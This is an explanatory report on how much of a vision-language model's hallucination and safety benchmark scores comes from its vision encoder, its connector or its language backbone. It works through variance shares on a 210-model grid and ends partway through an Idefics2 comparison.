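# How much of a vision-language model's hallucination and safety scores comes from its encoder, connector or language backbone

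## The parts of a vision-language model and what a share of variance means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. Developers build most of them by joining a vision encoder to a language backbone with a small trained module called the connector. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into feature vectors, and it is usually pretrained on its own. The language backbone is a pretrained language model like those behind text chatbots.

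Vision-language models hallucinate, meaning they describe things the image does not contain, and they sometimes comply with harmful requests. Benchmarks score both failings. When two models score differently, a developer would like to know which part is responsible in order to decide whether to look for a better encoder or a different language model. This is hard to determine, partly because developers train the parts together and partly because "responsible" has several meanings, which give different answers when the effect of one part depends on another.

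### From an image to an answer

Most later comparisons copy the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a woman talking on a phone and asks, "Is there a bench in the image?"

The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It has 24 layers and about 0.3 billion parameters. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of squares and, as *Imp* (2024) describes, outputs one feature vector for each square, 576 in all.

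The language backbone works on word embeddings, one vector of fixed width for each word or piece of a word, so the connector has to convert these image features into the same form. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single trained matrix W. It multiplies the image features Z to give the language backbone's input, H = W·Z. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5 and found that this improved the model.

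The mapped image vectors are then placed before the embedded words of the question, as *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) describes for this family of models. The language backbone processes the combined sequence and generates its answer one token at a time. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this backbone is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) and more than twenty times as many parameters as the encoder. Any visual information about a bench in this particular photograph reaches the backbone only through those 576 vectors. However, the backbone can be biased toward answering yes, or associate being on the phone with sitting on something, without any image.

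Some models instead use a cross-attention design, in which extra layers spread through the language model read the image features. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs. With the pretrained encoder and language model frozen, its cross-attention version had 2 billion trainable parameters. A connector can therefore be anything from a single matrix to a module larger than many complete language models.

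### Two training stages

The encoder and the backbone are already pretrained, but the connector is trained from scratch. Training then usually has two stages, and in both the model learns to predict the next token of a target text.

| Stage | Vision encoder | Connector | Language backbone | Data in LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment stage | frozen | trained | frozen | 558,000 image-caption pairs |
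| Instruction tuning | frozen | trained | trained | 665,000 instruction samples |

A part is "frozen" if training does not change its weights. The alignment stage matches image features to the word embeddings of one language model, and the name does not refer to human values. Papers also call this stage pretraining or, confusingly, mid-training. Instruction tuning then uses questions and answers about images to teach the model to do what a user asks, in the format the user wants.

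Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on a single machine with eight graphics processors, taking about 6 hours for the alignment stage and about 20 for instruction tuning. This recipe is quick enough that researchers can repeat it with many combinations of parts. Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-MORE*, held it fixed while they changed language backbones and encoders. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the same two stages to train 210 models.

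Some models are trained differently. Laurençon and colleagues also adapted the two pretrained networks, using LoRA (small trainable matrices added to frozen weights) because training diverged when they unfroze everything. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* reports fine-tuning the entire LLaVA-1.5 model, including the encoder. InstructBLIP, an earlier model, kept its language backbone frozen during instruction tuning.

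A connector is trained to translate one particular encoder's features for one particular backbone, so a new encoder normally needs a new connector. Instruction tuning also changes the backbone's weights while it processes that encoder's features, so the backbone in the finished model differs from the one originally released. In most studies, therefore, "the effect of the encoder" means the effect of swapping the encoder and repeating the whole training recipe.

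### POPE, CHAIR and attack success rate

The oldest of the common hallucination measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced for captions. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto 80 object types from COCO (a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects), and checks each against the labels and human captions for that image. Two ratios follow:

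CHAIR per instance = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per sentence = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Lower is better for both scores. One captioning model described a woman on the phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so it scores 0.33 per instance and 1.00 per sentence.

Current papers mostly ask for long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts models to describe the image in detail and allows up to 512 new tokens, and *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies the same limit to 500 random COCO images. The wording of the prompt can change the scores a lot. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its per-sentence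 score rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent, and its rank against another model on the per-instance score changed too. Longer captions leave more room for errors, so a language backbone that tends to produce long answers can look worse on CHAIR even if the model recognises objects just as well. A backbone that produces short answers can look better because it leaves things out. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present in the image that the caption mentions.

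Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the parsing and the dependence on length. It consists of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole image collection (the popular split), or from those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture (the adversarial split). A split with 500 images and six questions per image has 3,000 questions, but versions differ in size. Cocchi and colleagues count 8,910 questions over the three splits, while *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a version with three image collections and 27,000 questions.

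Papers also differ in what they report. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) gives F1, and so did the LLaVA-1.5 paper. F1 combines precision (among the questions to which the model answered yes, the share where yes was right) with recall (among the questions where yes was right, the share to which it answered yes):

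F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Now take a model that answers yes to everything, on a test where a share p of the correct answers is yes. Its recall is 1, because it misses no present object. Its precision is p, because a share p of its yeses is right. Hence

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

and with p equal to one half this comes to two thirds, or 66.7 on the usual scale. A coin-flipper gets 50 on the same test, and a model that always answers no gets 0. All three have an accuracy of 50.

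In the tests by Li and colleagues, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial splits and scored 50.00 in accuracy and 66.67 in F1. LLaVA answered yes 99 per cent of the time on the adversarial split and had an F1 of 66.98. Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question (66.67 to 68.65). This is weak evidence, since a model that answers yes to nearly everything will score close to 66.7 under any wording.

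An F1 of 67 is therefore a floor for a model that answers yes to almost everything. A good model that scores 86 on both measures beats such a model by 19 points of F1 but 36 points of accuracy, so the choice of metric affects any later arithmetic. The collapse into yes answers may also have nothing to do with the encoder. Liu and colleagues say LLaVA tends to answer yes because its training data lacked yes-or-no questions.

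Safety benchmarks mostly report an attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests with which the model complies, so lower is better. The judge of what counts as compliance may be a human reader, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and rates from different judges are not directly comparable. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0. So does a model that cannot read harmful requests placed inside the image, so a poor encoder would make the model look safe.

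### Splitting a table of scores

Suppose that a researcher trains every combination of a encoders and b backbones and puts each model's score into a table, with encoders as rows and backbones as columns. This is a full factorial design, and each combination is a cell. The standard way to analyse such a table is to write each score as a sum:

score = grand mean + encoder effect + backbone effect + interaction + noise

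The grand mean is the average of the whole table. An encoder's effect is its row average minus the grand mean, and a backbone's effect is its column average minus the grand mean. The interaction is how much better or worse an encoder and backbone do together than the grand mean plus their two effects. Noise includes run noise (the same recipe with another random seed gives a slightly different model) and item noise (another sample of questions gives a slightly different score). Errors in a benchmark's labels add to these.

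To compare the sizes of these pieces, one squares them and adds them up over the table. SS stands for "sum of squares":

SS(encoder) = b × sum over encoders of (row mean − grand mean)²

SS(backbone) = a × sum over backbones of (column mean − grand mean)²

SS(interaction) = sum over cells of (score − row mean − column mean + grand mean)²

SS(total) = sum over cells of (score − grand mean)²

When every cell holds exactly one model, the first three add up to the fourth. A component's variance share, written η² ("eta squared"), is its sum of squares divided by the total. An η² of 0.6 for the encoder means differences between row averages make up 60 per cent of the squared variation in the table.

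If each cell has only one trained model, the interaction term also includes noise, and separating the two requires repeated training runs. The pieces add up to the total variance only if every cell has the same number of models. In a collection with gaps, where strong encoders mostly come with strong backbones, part of the variation can't be attributed to either component alone.

### One average effect, two tables

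Take two invented encoders, P and Q, two invented backbones, X and Y, and scores in POPE accuracy, with no noise.

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Encoder Q | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Column mean | 81 | 83 | 82 |

The effects here are additive. Switching from encoder P to Q adds 6 points with either backbone, and switching from backbone X to Y adds 2 points with either encoder. The row means are each 3 points from the grand mean, so SS(encoder) = 2 × (9 + 9) = 36. The column means are each 1 point away, so SS(backbone) = 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The interaction is zero in every cell, so the total sum of squares is 40 and the encoder's share is 36/40, or 90 per cent.

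Now change the four scores and leave all the averages alone.

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 81 | 77 | 79 |
| Encoder Q | 81 | 89 | 85 |
| Column mean | 81 | 83 | 82 |

SS(encoder) is still 36 and SS(backbone) is still 4, because they depend only on the averages. But every cell is now 3 points above or below the score that the two effects predict, so SS(interaction) = 4 × 9 = 36 and the total is 76. The encoder's share drops to 47 per cent, the interaction also accounts for 47 per cent, and the backbone accounts for 5 per cent. The better encoder adds nothing with backbone X and 12 points with backbone Y. Its average effect is still 6 points, although it doesn't add 6 points with either backbone.

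The encoder's share of the 8-point gap between P with X (81) and Q with Y (89) depends on which part changes first. If the encoder changes first, the score stays at 81, and the new backbone then adds all 8 points. If the backbone changes first, the score falls to 77, and the new encoder then adds 12. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives the encoder 6 points and the backbone 2, but that is a convention for dividing an effect that the two parts produce together. In the additive table, the encoder contributes 6 points whichever part changes first.

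Such reversals occur in practice. Laurençon and colleagues crossed two ways of joining image and text with two ways of training, and averaged scores over four tasks. Cross-attention scored 66.7 against 60.3 for the autoregressive design when the pretrained networks were frozen, but 67.3 against 69.5 when they were trained with LoRA. (The paper's text gives the autoregressive design's gain from LoRA as 12.9 points, but its table gives 9.2.) Averaged over both kinds of training, cross-attention is ahead by 2.1 points, but the team sensibly built its model on the autoregressive design because it planned to train with LoRA. By the formulas above, the interaction accounts for 39 per cent of the variation among these four scores, including any noise they contain.

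### Average effect, variance share and cause

Claims about what an encoder or a backbone "contributes" usually answer one of three questions, and a good answer to one may not be a good answer to the others.

For a developer who must choose an encoder before a backbone, the useful number is the encoder's main effect, the average change in score when one encoder is swapped for the other. It is 6 points in both invented tables. This average covers only the backbones tested and weights them equally, so for a developer who already knows the backbone, the change in that backbone's column is more useful.

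The encoder's variance share is the fraction of the variation in scores among a collection of models that is associated with the choice of encoder. It depends on which models are included, even when the effect of every swap stays the same. If backbone X in the additive table were replaced with a much weaker one that scores 68 with P and 74 with Q, switching from P to Q would still add exactly 6 points, but SS(backbone) would rise to 144 and the encoder's share would fall from 90 to 20 per cent. Including a very weak encoder can raise the share again. The share also measures differences between models, not the proportion of hallucinations the encoder causes. If all the encoders in a study were equally bad at representing benches, the encoder's share would be zero, even though the encoders might be causing every bench the models hallucinate.

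Why one particular model scored poorly is a causal question, and answering it requires comparing that model with a version that has one part changed. In the second table, the model combining P with Y scores 77. A better encoder would raise its score by 12, to 89, and the other backbone would raise it by 4, to 81. Both parts are therefore causes of the low score in the ordinary sense, and the average encoder effect of 6 matches neither gain.

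Before vision-language models took their present form, Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the cause of individual wrong words in image captions. They compared each error with the predictions of two models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of broccoli, one captioning system wrote "and a fork" when there was no fork. The image-only model had not predicted a fork, but the words-only model had ranked it first. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this sort. Such errors may still originate on the image side, because a system may fall back on what usually comes next when the image features are too poor to rule it out. A better encoder could then remove an error that looks purely linguistic, so this pattern doesn't establish that the language side was to blame or that a different language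 model would have fixed the error.

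## Seventy encoders crossed with three language models

Separating the parts' effects by experiment takes many trained models. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published scores for 210 models, one for every pairing of 70 vision encoders with three small language backbones. They needed the scores to test a method that predicts an encoder's performance without training a full model around it. The pairings form a full factorial design, so the formulas for variance shares apply directly to the scores.

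Yang and colleagues report all the scores but do not divide the variance among the components. The sums of squares and shares below were calculated for this report from their table.

### How the 210 models differ

The three backbones are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, two generations of the same model family, and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. All three are about the same size, at 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, so a gap between their scores must come mostly from something else, such as their training.

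The encoders vary much more. Of the 70, 43 learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did. Another 11 learned from images alone, seven learned by reconstructing images, four learned by imitating other encoders, and the last five turn an image into discrete codes. Yang and colleagues count each input resolution as a separate encoder, so two families trained on image-text pairs, Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2, account for 15 entries each.

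All 210 models went through the two training stages of LLaVA-1.5, on the same data and with the encoder frozen throughout. Each encoder-backbone pair had its own two-layer connector. The learning rates were the same for every pair, at 0.001 for the connector in the alignment stage, then 0.0001 for the connector and 0.00001 for the backbone in the second stage.

This controls for a great deal, but the encoder and backbone comparisons still reflect more than differences between the pretrained networks. The recipe runs each encoder at its own resolution and passes every patch to the backbone. CLIP at 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 image vectors, while a SigLIP2 encoder with the same patch size at 384 pixels gives 27 × 27 = 729. A gain from the second encoder may therefore come from better features or from more image vectors. On the language side, a learning rate that suits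 Qwen3 may not suit SmolLM2, and poor tuning would then look like a weak backbone in the results.

Yang and colleagues tested every model on the same examples from 11 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 from each. The benchmarks cover general questions about images, science and exam questions, charts, documents, text in photographs, captions and object hallucination (POPE, scored by F1). The grid has one trained model for each pairing of encoder and language model, with no repeats under other random seeds.

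The highest average over the 11 benchmarks goes to a different encoder with each backbone:

| Backbone | Best encoder | Average | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | SigLIP2 So400m/16 (512) | 54.97 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 | SigLIP2 ViT-G/16 (384) | 54.56 | 0.50 |
| SmolLM2 | MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14 (378) | 45.93 | 0.07 |

(In these names the letters give the network's size, the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and the number in brackets is the input resolution.) Yang and colleagues write that these differences confirm that no single encoder is best for every backbone, but leads of half a point or less between single runs are too small to confirm that. SigLIP2 So400m/14 at 384 pixels comes second with both Qwen models and third with SmolLM2. A developer who chose it without knowing the backbone would have scored at most 0.50 points below the best encoder.

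### Nine POPE scores, step by step

Three encoders are enough to show the calculation: OpenAI's CLIP, the SigLIP2 model that did well with every backbone, and Meta's DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

| POPE F1 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (224) | 89.18 | 85.21 | 66.59 | 80.33 |
| SigLIP2 So400m/14 (384) | 89.98 | 91.61 | 84.84 | 88.81 |
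| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 88.81 | 87.46 | 67.41 | 81.23 |
| Column mean | 89.32 | 88.09 | 72.95 | 83.45 |

With a grand mean of 83.45, the encoder effects are −3.13 for CLIP, +5.36 for SigLIP2 and −2.23 for DINOv2. Each row has three cells, so

SS(encoder) = 3 × (3.13² + 5.36² + 2.23²) ≈ 130

The backbone effects are +5.87 for Qwen2.5, +4.64 for Qwen3 and −10.51 for SmolLM2, hence

SS(backbone) = 3 × (5.87² + 4.64² + 10.51²) ≈ 499

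For the interaction, take SigLIP2 with SmolLM2. The two effects predict a score of 83.45 + 5.36 − 10.51 = 78.30, but the model gets 84.84, which is 6.54 more. The same subtraction in every cell gives:

| Score minus prediction | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +2.98 | +0.24 | −3.23 |
| SigLIP2 | −4.70 | −1.84 | +6.54 |
| DINOv2 | +1.71 | +1.59 | −3.31 |

The squares of these nine numbers add up to 104. The total is 130 + 499 + 104 = 733, so the shares are about 18 per cent for the encoder, 68 per cent for the backbone, and 14 per cent for interaction plus noise.

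In these figures, object hallucination appears to depend mainly on the language backbone, but nearly all of the backbone's share comes from SmolLM2. The two Qwen columns differ by only 1.2 points on average. The gain from a better encoder also depends heavily on the language model. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 adds 8.5 points on average, but the gain is 0.8 with Qwen2.5, 6.4 with Qwen3 and 18.3 with SmolLM2.

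### Other samples give other shares

Without SmolLM2, the total sum of squares falls from 733 to 24, because the six remaining models all score between 85 and 92. The encoder accounts for 58 per cent of that total, the backbone for 9, and interaction plus noise for 33. The encoder's share more than triples, even though the average gain from replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 drops from 8.5 points to 3.6.

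The next calculation includes SmolLM2 again and adds a weak encoder, Web-SSL MAE 1B, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of images. It scores 70.41 with Qwen2.5 and 66.28 with each of the other two backbones. With this fourth row, the encoder's share is 53 per cent, the backbone's 32, and the remainder 15. The other nine models and their scores are unchanged.

The full grid gives yet another answer:

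| Models included | Encoder | Backbone | Interaction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 encoders, 3 backbones | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| 3 encoders, the two Qwen backbones | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| 4 encoders (with Web-SSL MAE 1B), 3 backbones | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| All 70 encoders, 3 backbones | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| All 70 encoders, the two Qwen backbones | 80% | 0% | 20% |

(Rounding makes the fourth row add up to 101.) In the last row, the backbone's share is practically zero because the average scores over 70 encoders are almost the same for Qwen2.5 (80.5) and Qwen3 (80.4). SmolLM2 averages 69.0. The backbone's share therefore depends on which models are tested. With only the Qwen models, the encoder explains four fifths of the variation in POPE scores and the backbone practically none, but with three good encoders and all three backbones, the backbone explains two thirds.

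The 33 per cent share depends on which encoders are in the pool, even when all 70 are used. The pool includes several that few developers would consider for a product, such as the small DINO models from 2021, and these widen the spread between encoders. It also includes many near-duplicates from the SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP families. A developer choosing among five strong encoders faces a much narrower range, and would learn more from comparing particular pairs of encoder and language model than from any share calculated from the full table.

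### Scores near the always-yes floor

The score of 66.28 occurs twice in the row for Web-SSL MAE 1B and eight times in the whole grid. Five of the eight models use SmolLM2, two use Qwen3 and one uses Qwen2.5. Their encoders range from EUPE ViT-T, one of the smallest in the pool, to SigLIP2 So400m/16 at 512 pixels, which ranks first overall when paired with Qwen2.5. The eight models probably give the same answer to nearly every question, since models built so differently are unlikely to make the same mix of mistakes by chance.

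Rearranging the F1 formula for an always-yes model gives the share p of questions whose correct answer is yes:

p = F1 ÷ (2 − F1) = 0.6628 ÷ 1.3372 ≈ 0.496

This is close to the even split Li and colleagues used when they built POPE, so a model that always answers yes should score about 66.28 on the sampled questions. This is an inference from the scores, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often each model answered yes.

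The fit is not perfect. On exactly 1,000 questions, an always-yes model would score 66.22 if 495 had the answer yes and 66.31 if 496 did. POPE's construction may explain the difference. According to *RePOPE* (2025), the three splits share their 1,500 yes questions and differ only in the no questions. If the evaluation sampled 1,000 distinct questions and then counted each yes question once for every split it belongs to, the scored total would exceed 1,000 and the two answers would still be roughly balanced. If it counted each distinct question only once, yes would be the right answer only about a quarter of the time, and an always-yes model would score around 40.

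In the SmolLM2 column, 36 of the 70 scores lie within 2 points of this 66.28 floor, compared with five in each Qwen column. The 36 include CLIP and DINOv2, the two low scores in the worked example. A model that leans heavily towards yes will score near 66 whatever its encoder contributes. A model can score below the floor by answering no too often or by choosing badly. The lowest POPE score in the grid is 46.47, for MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels with SmolLM2.

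Two models with SmolLM2 show how much a floor score can conceal. Both have a POPE score of 66.28.

| | POPE | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 So400m/16 (512) | 66.28 | 40.89 | 47.27 | 42.37 |
| Web-SSL MAE 1B | 66.28 | 8.16 | 1.54 | 23.84 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The first model reads signs and describes scenes fairly well, while the second can barely do either. Their POPE scores are identical, probably because both answer yes to almost every question. A better encoder gives SmolLM2 more visual information, but this F1 score does not reflect the improvement.

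### How a floor looks like an interaction

Suppose that encoders and backbones had purely additive effects on some underlying ability, and that POPE scores could not fall below 66. In an invented example, a better encoder adds 15 points to that ability with either backbone, and a weaker backbone subtracts 25 points with either encoder.

| | Underlying: strong backbone | Underlying: weak backbone | Measured: strong backbone | Measured: weak backbone |
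|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker encoder | 75 | 50 | 75 | 66 |
| Better encoder | 90 | 65 | 90 | 66 |

In the underlying scores, the encoder's share is 26 per cent, the backbone's is 74 and the interaction's is zero. In the measured scores, the better encoder adds 15 points with the strong backbone and nothing with the weak one, so the shares become 15 per cent for the encoder, 71 for the backbone and 15 for the interaction. The better encoder also raises the underlying score with the weak backbone, but the test doesn't register the improvement, so the measured table seems to show that the weak backbone can't use a better encoder.

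These measured shares happen to be close to the 18, 68 and 14 per cent of the worked example, but the pattern is different. In the measured grid, the encoder gain is largest with the weaker backbone, SmolLM2, where SigLIP2 scores well above the floor and CLIP and DINOv2 score at it. This could happen if slightly better image features were enough to stop SmolLM2 from answering yes by default. The jump from 67 to 85 would then come from that change in its answers, and would overstate how much better the model had become at recognising objects.

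The averages over all 11 benchmarks give a rough check, as they depend much less on yes-or-no answers. For the same nine models they are:

| Average of 11 benchmarks | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (224) | 49.76 | 47.83 | 40.51 |
| SigLIP2 So400m/14 (384) | 54.49 | 54.06 | 45.57 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.42 | 40.48 | 34.99 |

Here, replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 adds 4.7, 6.2 and 5.1 points, so the gain is nearly the same with every backbone. The encoder's share is 58 per cent, the backbone's is 41, and interaction plus noise make up the remaining 1 per cent. SmolLM2 is still clearly the weakest backbone, but it gains about as much from a better encoder as the others do.

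Some of the difference from the POPE result is to be expected. Averaging 11 scores reduces noise, and it would also shrink an interaction specific to hallucination because the other benchmarks test different abilities. Still, the result makes it hard to argue from POPE that SmolLM2 is incompatible with CLIP or DINOv2 in general. It is more plausible that POPE's F1 behaves oddly when a model leans towards yes. Anyone with the models' answers could settle much of this without further training by computing the accuracy and proportion of yes answers for each cell.

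### Interaction or a bad run

The floor can't explain everything, because interaction plus noise still accounts for 20 per cent of the variation when only the Qwen models are included, and just ten of their 140 scores are near 66. The two Qwen backbones have almost equal average POPE scores, but the root-mean-square difference between an individual encoder's scores on the two is 6.6 points.

Some of these swings follow no obvious pattern. The largest DINOv2 encoder scores 88.81 with Qwen2.5 and 87.46 with Qwen3, but the next size down, ViT-L/14, falls from 89.85 to 74.44. The tiny EUPE ViT-T rises from 66.28 to 81.99. Some encoders may work better with one language model than another. It's also possible that a second run of the same pair would give a quite different score.

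Other experiments can suggest how much runs vary. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on a new way to train encoders, also reports POPE results for three encoders with two language models, but includes standard deviations over three random seeds. One of its SigLIP scores is 70.4, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The three encoders rank in the same order with both language models.

If the encoders did not interact at all with the two Qwen models in the larger grid, noise between runs would need a standard deviation of about 4.7 points to produce the swings. The standard deviation of 1.7 points from the *LeVLJEPA* experiments would account for only about an eighth of the leftover variance, so most of it would be real interaction. But the comparison is loose, because those experiments kept the language model frozen and trained only the connector. In the 210 models, the backbone was trained too, and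 a run in which it drifts into answering yes could lose 15 or 20 points. Such runs would make the noise much larger than 1.7 points.

The clearest puzzle in the grid is SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels. These are its averages over the 11 benchmarks, next to those of the same architecture at lower resolutions:

| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 50.76 | 49.12 | 42.35 |
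| 384 pixels | 53.01 | 52.56 | 45.86 |
| 512 pixels | 54.47 | 39.19 | 35.82 |

Raising the image resolution from 256 to 384 pixels improves scores with every backbone. Raising it further to 512 improves them slightly with Qwen2.5 but lowers them by 13 points with Qwen3 and 10 with SmolLM2. The loss is largest on questions about text in photographs, where higher resolution should help most. On these questions, the Qwen3 model drops from 45.17 to 12.06, barely above the 9.97 of DINOv2 ViT-G/14 with the same backbone.

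One explanation is that Qwen3 and SmolLM2 can't use this encoder's features under this recipe. Two separate runs with the encoder went badly, which would be an unlikely coincidence if failures were rare and independent. The number of image vectors is probably not the cause, because SigLIP2 So400m/16 at 512 pixels also produces 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors, and it averages 52.51 with Qwen3 and 42.37 with SmolLM2.

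The other explanation is that the two runs failed, perhaps because training became unstable or both used a wrong setting. Yang and colleagues used smaller batches for high-resolution encoders and accumulated gradients over more of them, which should leave the result unchanged but adds a possible source of error. A smaller SigLIP2 encoder, ViT-B/16, has a similar dip with Qwen3, averaging 46.91 at 256 pixels, 42.53 at 384 and 48.51 at 512. An incompatibility that appears at 384 pixels and disappears at 512 would be strange, so at least this dip looks more like a failed run.

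One run per cell is not enough to distinguish these explanations. If several new runs of the 512-pixel encoder with Qwen3 all scored near 39, the incompatibility would be real, at least for this recipe, but if they scored near 54, the published score would have been due to chance.

The uncertainty about one cell affects every share, not just the interaction. Across the four averages for the 384- and 512-pixel versions with the two Qwen backbones, the total sum of squares is 152, of which the encoder accounts for 23 per cent, the backbone for 41 and the interaction for 36. If a successful rerun raised the 39.19 to 54, the total would fall to 2.3, which would mean that one low score had produced almost all of the apparent encoder, backbone and interaction effects.

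### Are three backbones a sample of all backbones?

The shares so far describe only the models in the table. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how much the choice of backbone matters among small language models generally. Statisticians use fixed effects to describe the particular models tested and random effects to generalize beyond them.

With fixed effects, the components in the experiment are the ones of interest. The analysis estimates a separate effect for each, such as −10.51 for SmolLM2 in the worked example, and its conclusions apply to those components only. With random effects, the components stand for a larger population. *Conjugate distributions in hierarchical Bayesian ANOVA for computational efficiency* (2013) gives the usual assumption, which is that each component's effect is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero:

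backbone effect ~ N(0, σ²)

The main quantity to estimate is then σ², the variance of backbone effects in the population, rather than the effect of each backbone. If σ² is large, a developer who picks another backbone from the same population should expect a very different score.

The choice affects the shares even with the same nine scores. Noise and interaction make the column means differ somewhat even when the backbones are equally good on average, so a random-effects estimate subtracts this part. The traditional method first divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary freely once the mean is known. For the backbones, this gives 499 ÷ 2 = 249.6, and for interaction plus noise 104 ÷ 4 = 26.0. Then

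σ²(backbone) = (249.6 − 26.0) ÷ 3 = 74.5

where 3 is the number of encoders in each column. The same steps give 13.0 for the encoder, and the 26.0 for interaction plus noise stays as it is. As shares of their sum, these come to about 11 per cent for the encoder, 66 for the backbone and 23 for the rest, compared with 18, 68 and 14 before. A paper that reports a "variance share" therefore needs to specify which kind it means.

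The larger problem is that three backbones reveal little about the wider population of backbones. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, cites a common guideline from ecology that a random effect needs at least five levels, because its variance is hard to estimate from fewer. The same difficulty applies here, where each level is a backbone. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random*, likewise warn that the variance estimate can be imprecise when a factor has few levels.

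The size of the problem follows from a standard result, which a statistics workbook from the University of Sheffield sets out. If S² is the variance of n independent draws from a normal distribution with true variance σ², then (n − 1)S² ÷ σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Three backbones leave two degrees of freedom. The middle 95 per cent of that distribution runs from 0.0506 to 7.378, so the 95 per cent interval for σ² runs from

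2S² ÷ 7.378 ≈ 0.27 S²   to   2S² ÷ 0.0506 ≈ 40 S²

The upper end of the interval for the variance is nearly 150 times the lower end. On POPE, the three backbones' averages over all 70 encoders are 80.5, 80.4 and 69.0, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The square roots of the variance limits give an interval for the population's standard deviation of about 3.4 to 42 points. At the lower end, the choice of backbone would matter less than many choices of encoder. The upper end is hardly possible on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculation also leaves out the noise in the three averages, which is fairly small because each average covers 70 encoders.

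*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) analyses a practical example with the same problem, a data set in which one factor is a set of three operators. Four methods all gave rather wide intervals for the variation among operators, which the paper attributes to there being only three. The methods also disagreed on whether that variation could be zero, since one interval included zero and the other three did not.

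Thirty of the 70 encoders come from two families, so the encoders are not independent draws. If they were, the corresponding interval for the encoder variance would run from about 0.74 to 1.44 times the estimate. The real interval is wider, but the grid still estimates encoder variance far more precisely than backbone variance. Adding encoders would not narrow the backbone interval. Using ten independently chosen backbones would narrow it to between about 0.47 and 3.3 times the estimate.

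For these reasons, it makes more sense to treat the three backbones as fixed. Gomes points out that having few levels need not spoil the estimates of fixed effects, and the grid supports some conclusions about the backbones it contains. Under this recipe, SmolLM2 scores about 11 points lower on POPE than either Qwen model on average, and the two Qwen models score almost the same. Applying the backbone's 38 per cent share to language models in general would mean treating these three as a random sample, but two come from the same family and the third produces nearly all of the difference.

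## Changing one component at a time: Idefics2 and the LLaMA generations

Few research groups can afford to train 210 models, so the usual way to find out what a component contributes is to replace it in a working recipe, retrain and compare the two scores. The best-known results of this kind come from the development of Idefics2, an open 8-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2024. Laurençon and colleagues tested several encoders and language backbones before building it. They concluded that, for a fixed number of parameters, the quality of the language backbone affects the finished model more than the quality of the vision encoder does.

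### The two Idefics2 swaps

Every trial used the cross-attention design and ran for 6,000 training steps. The score was an average over four benchmarks, none of which measures hallucination or safety: general questions about photographs (VQAv2), questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), questions that need outside knowledge (OKVQA) and captioning (COCO).

| Part replaced | Old part | New part | Gain |
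|---|---|---|---|
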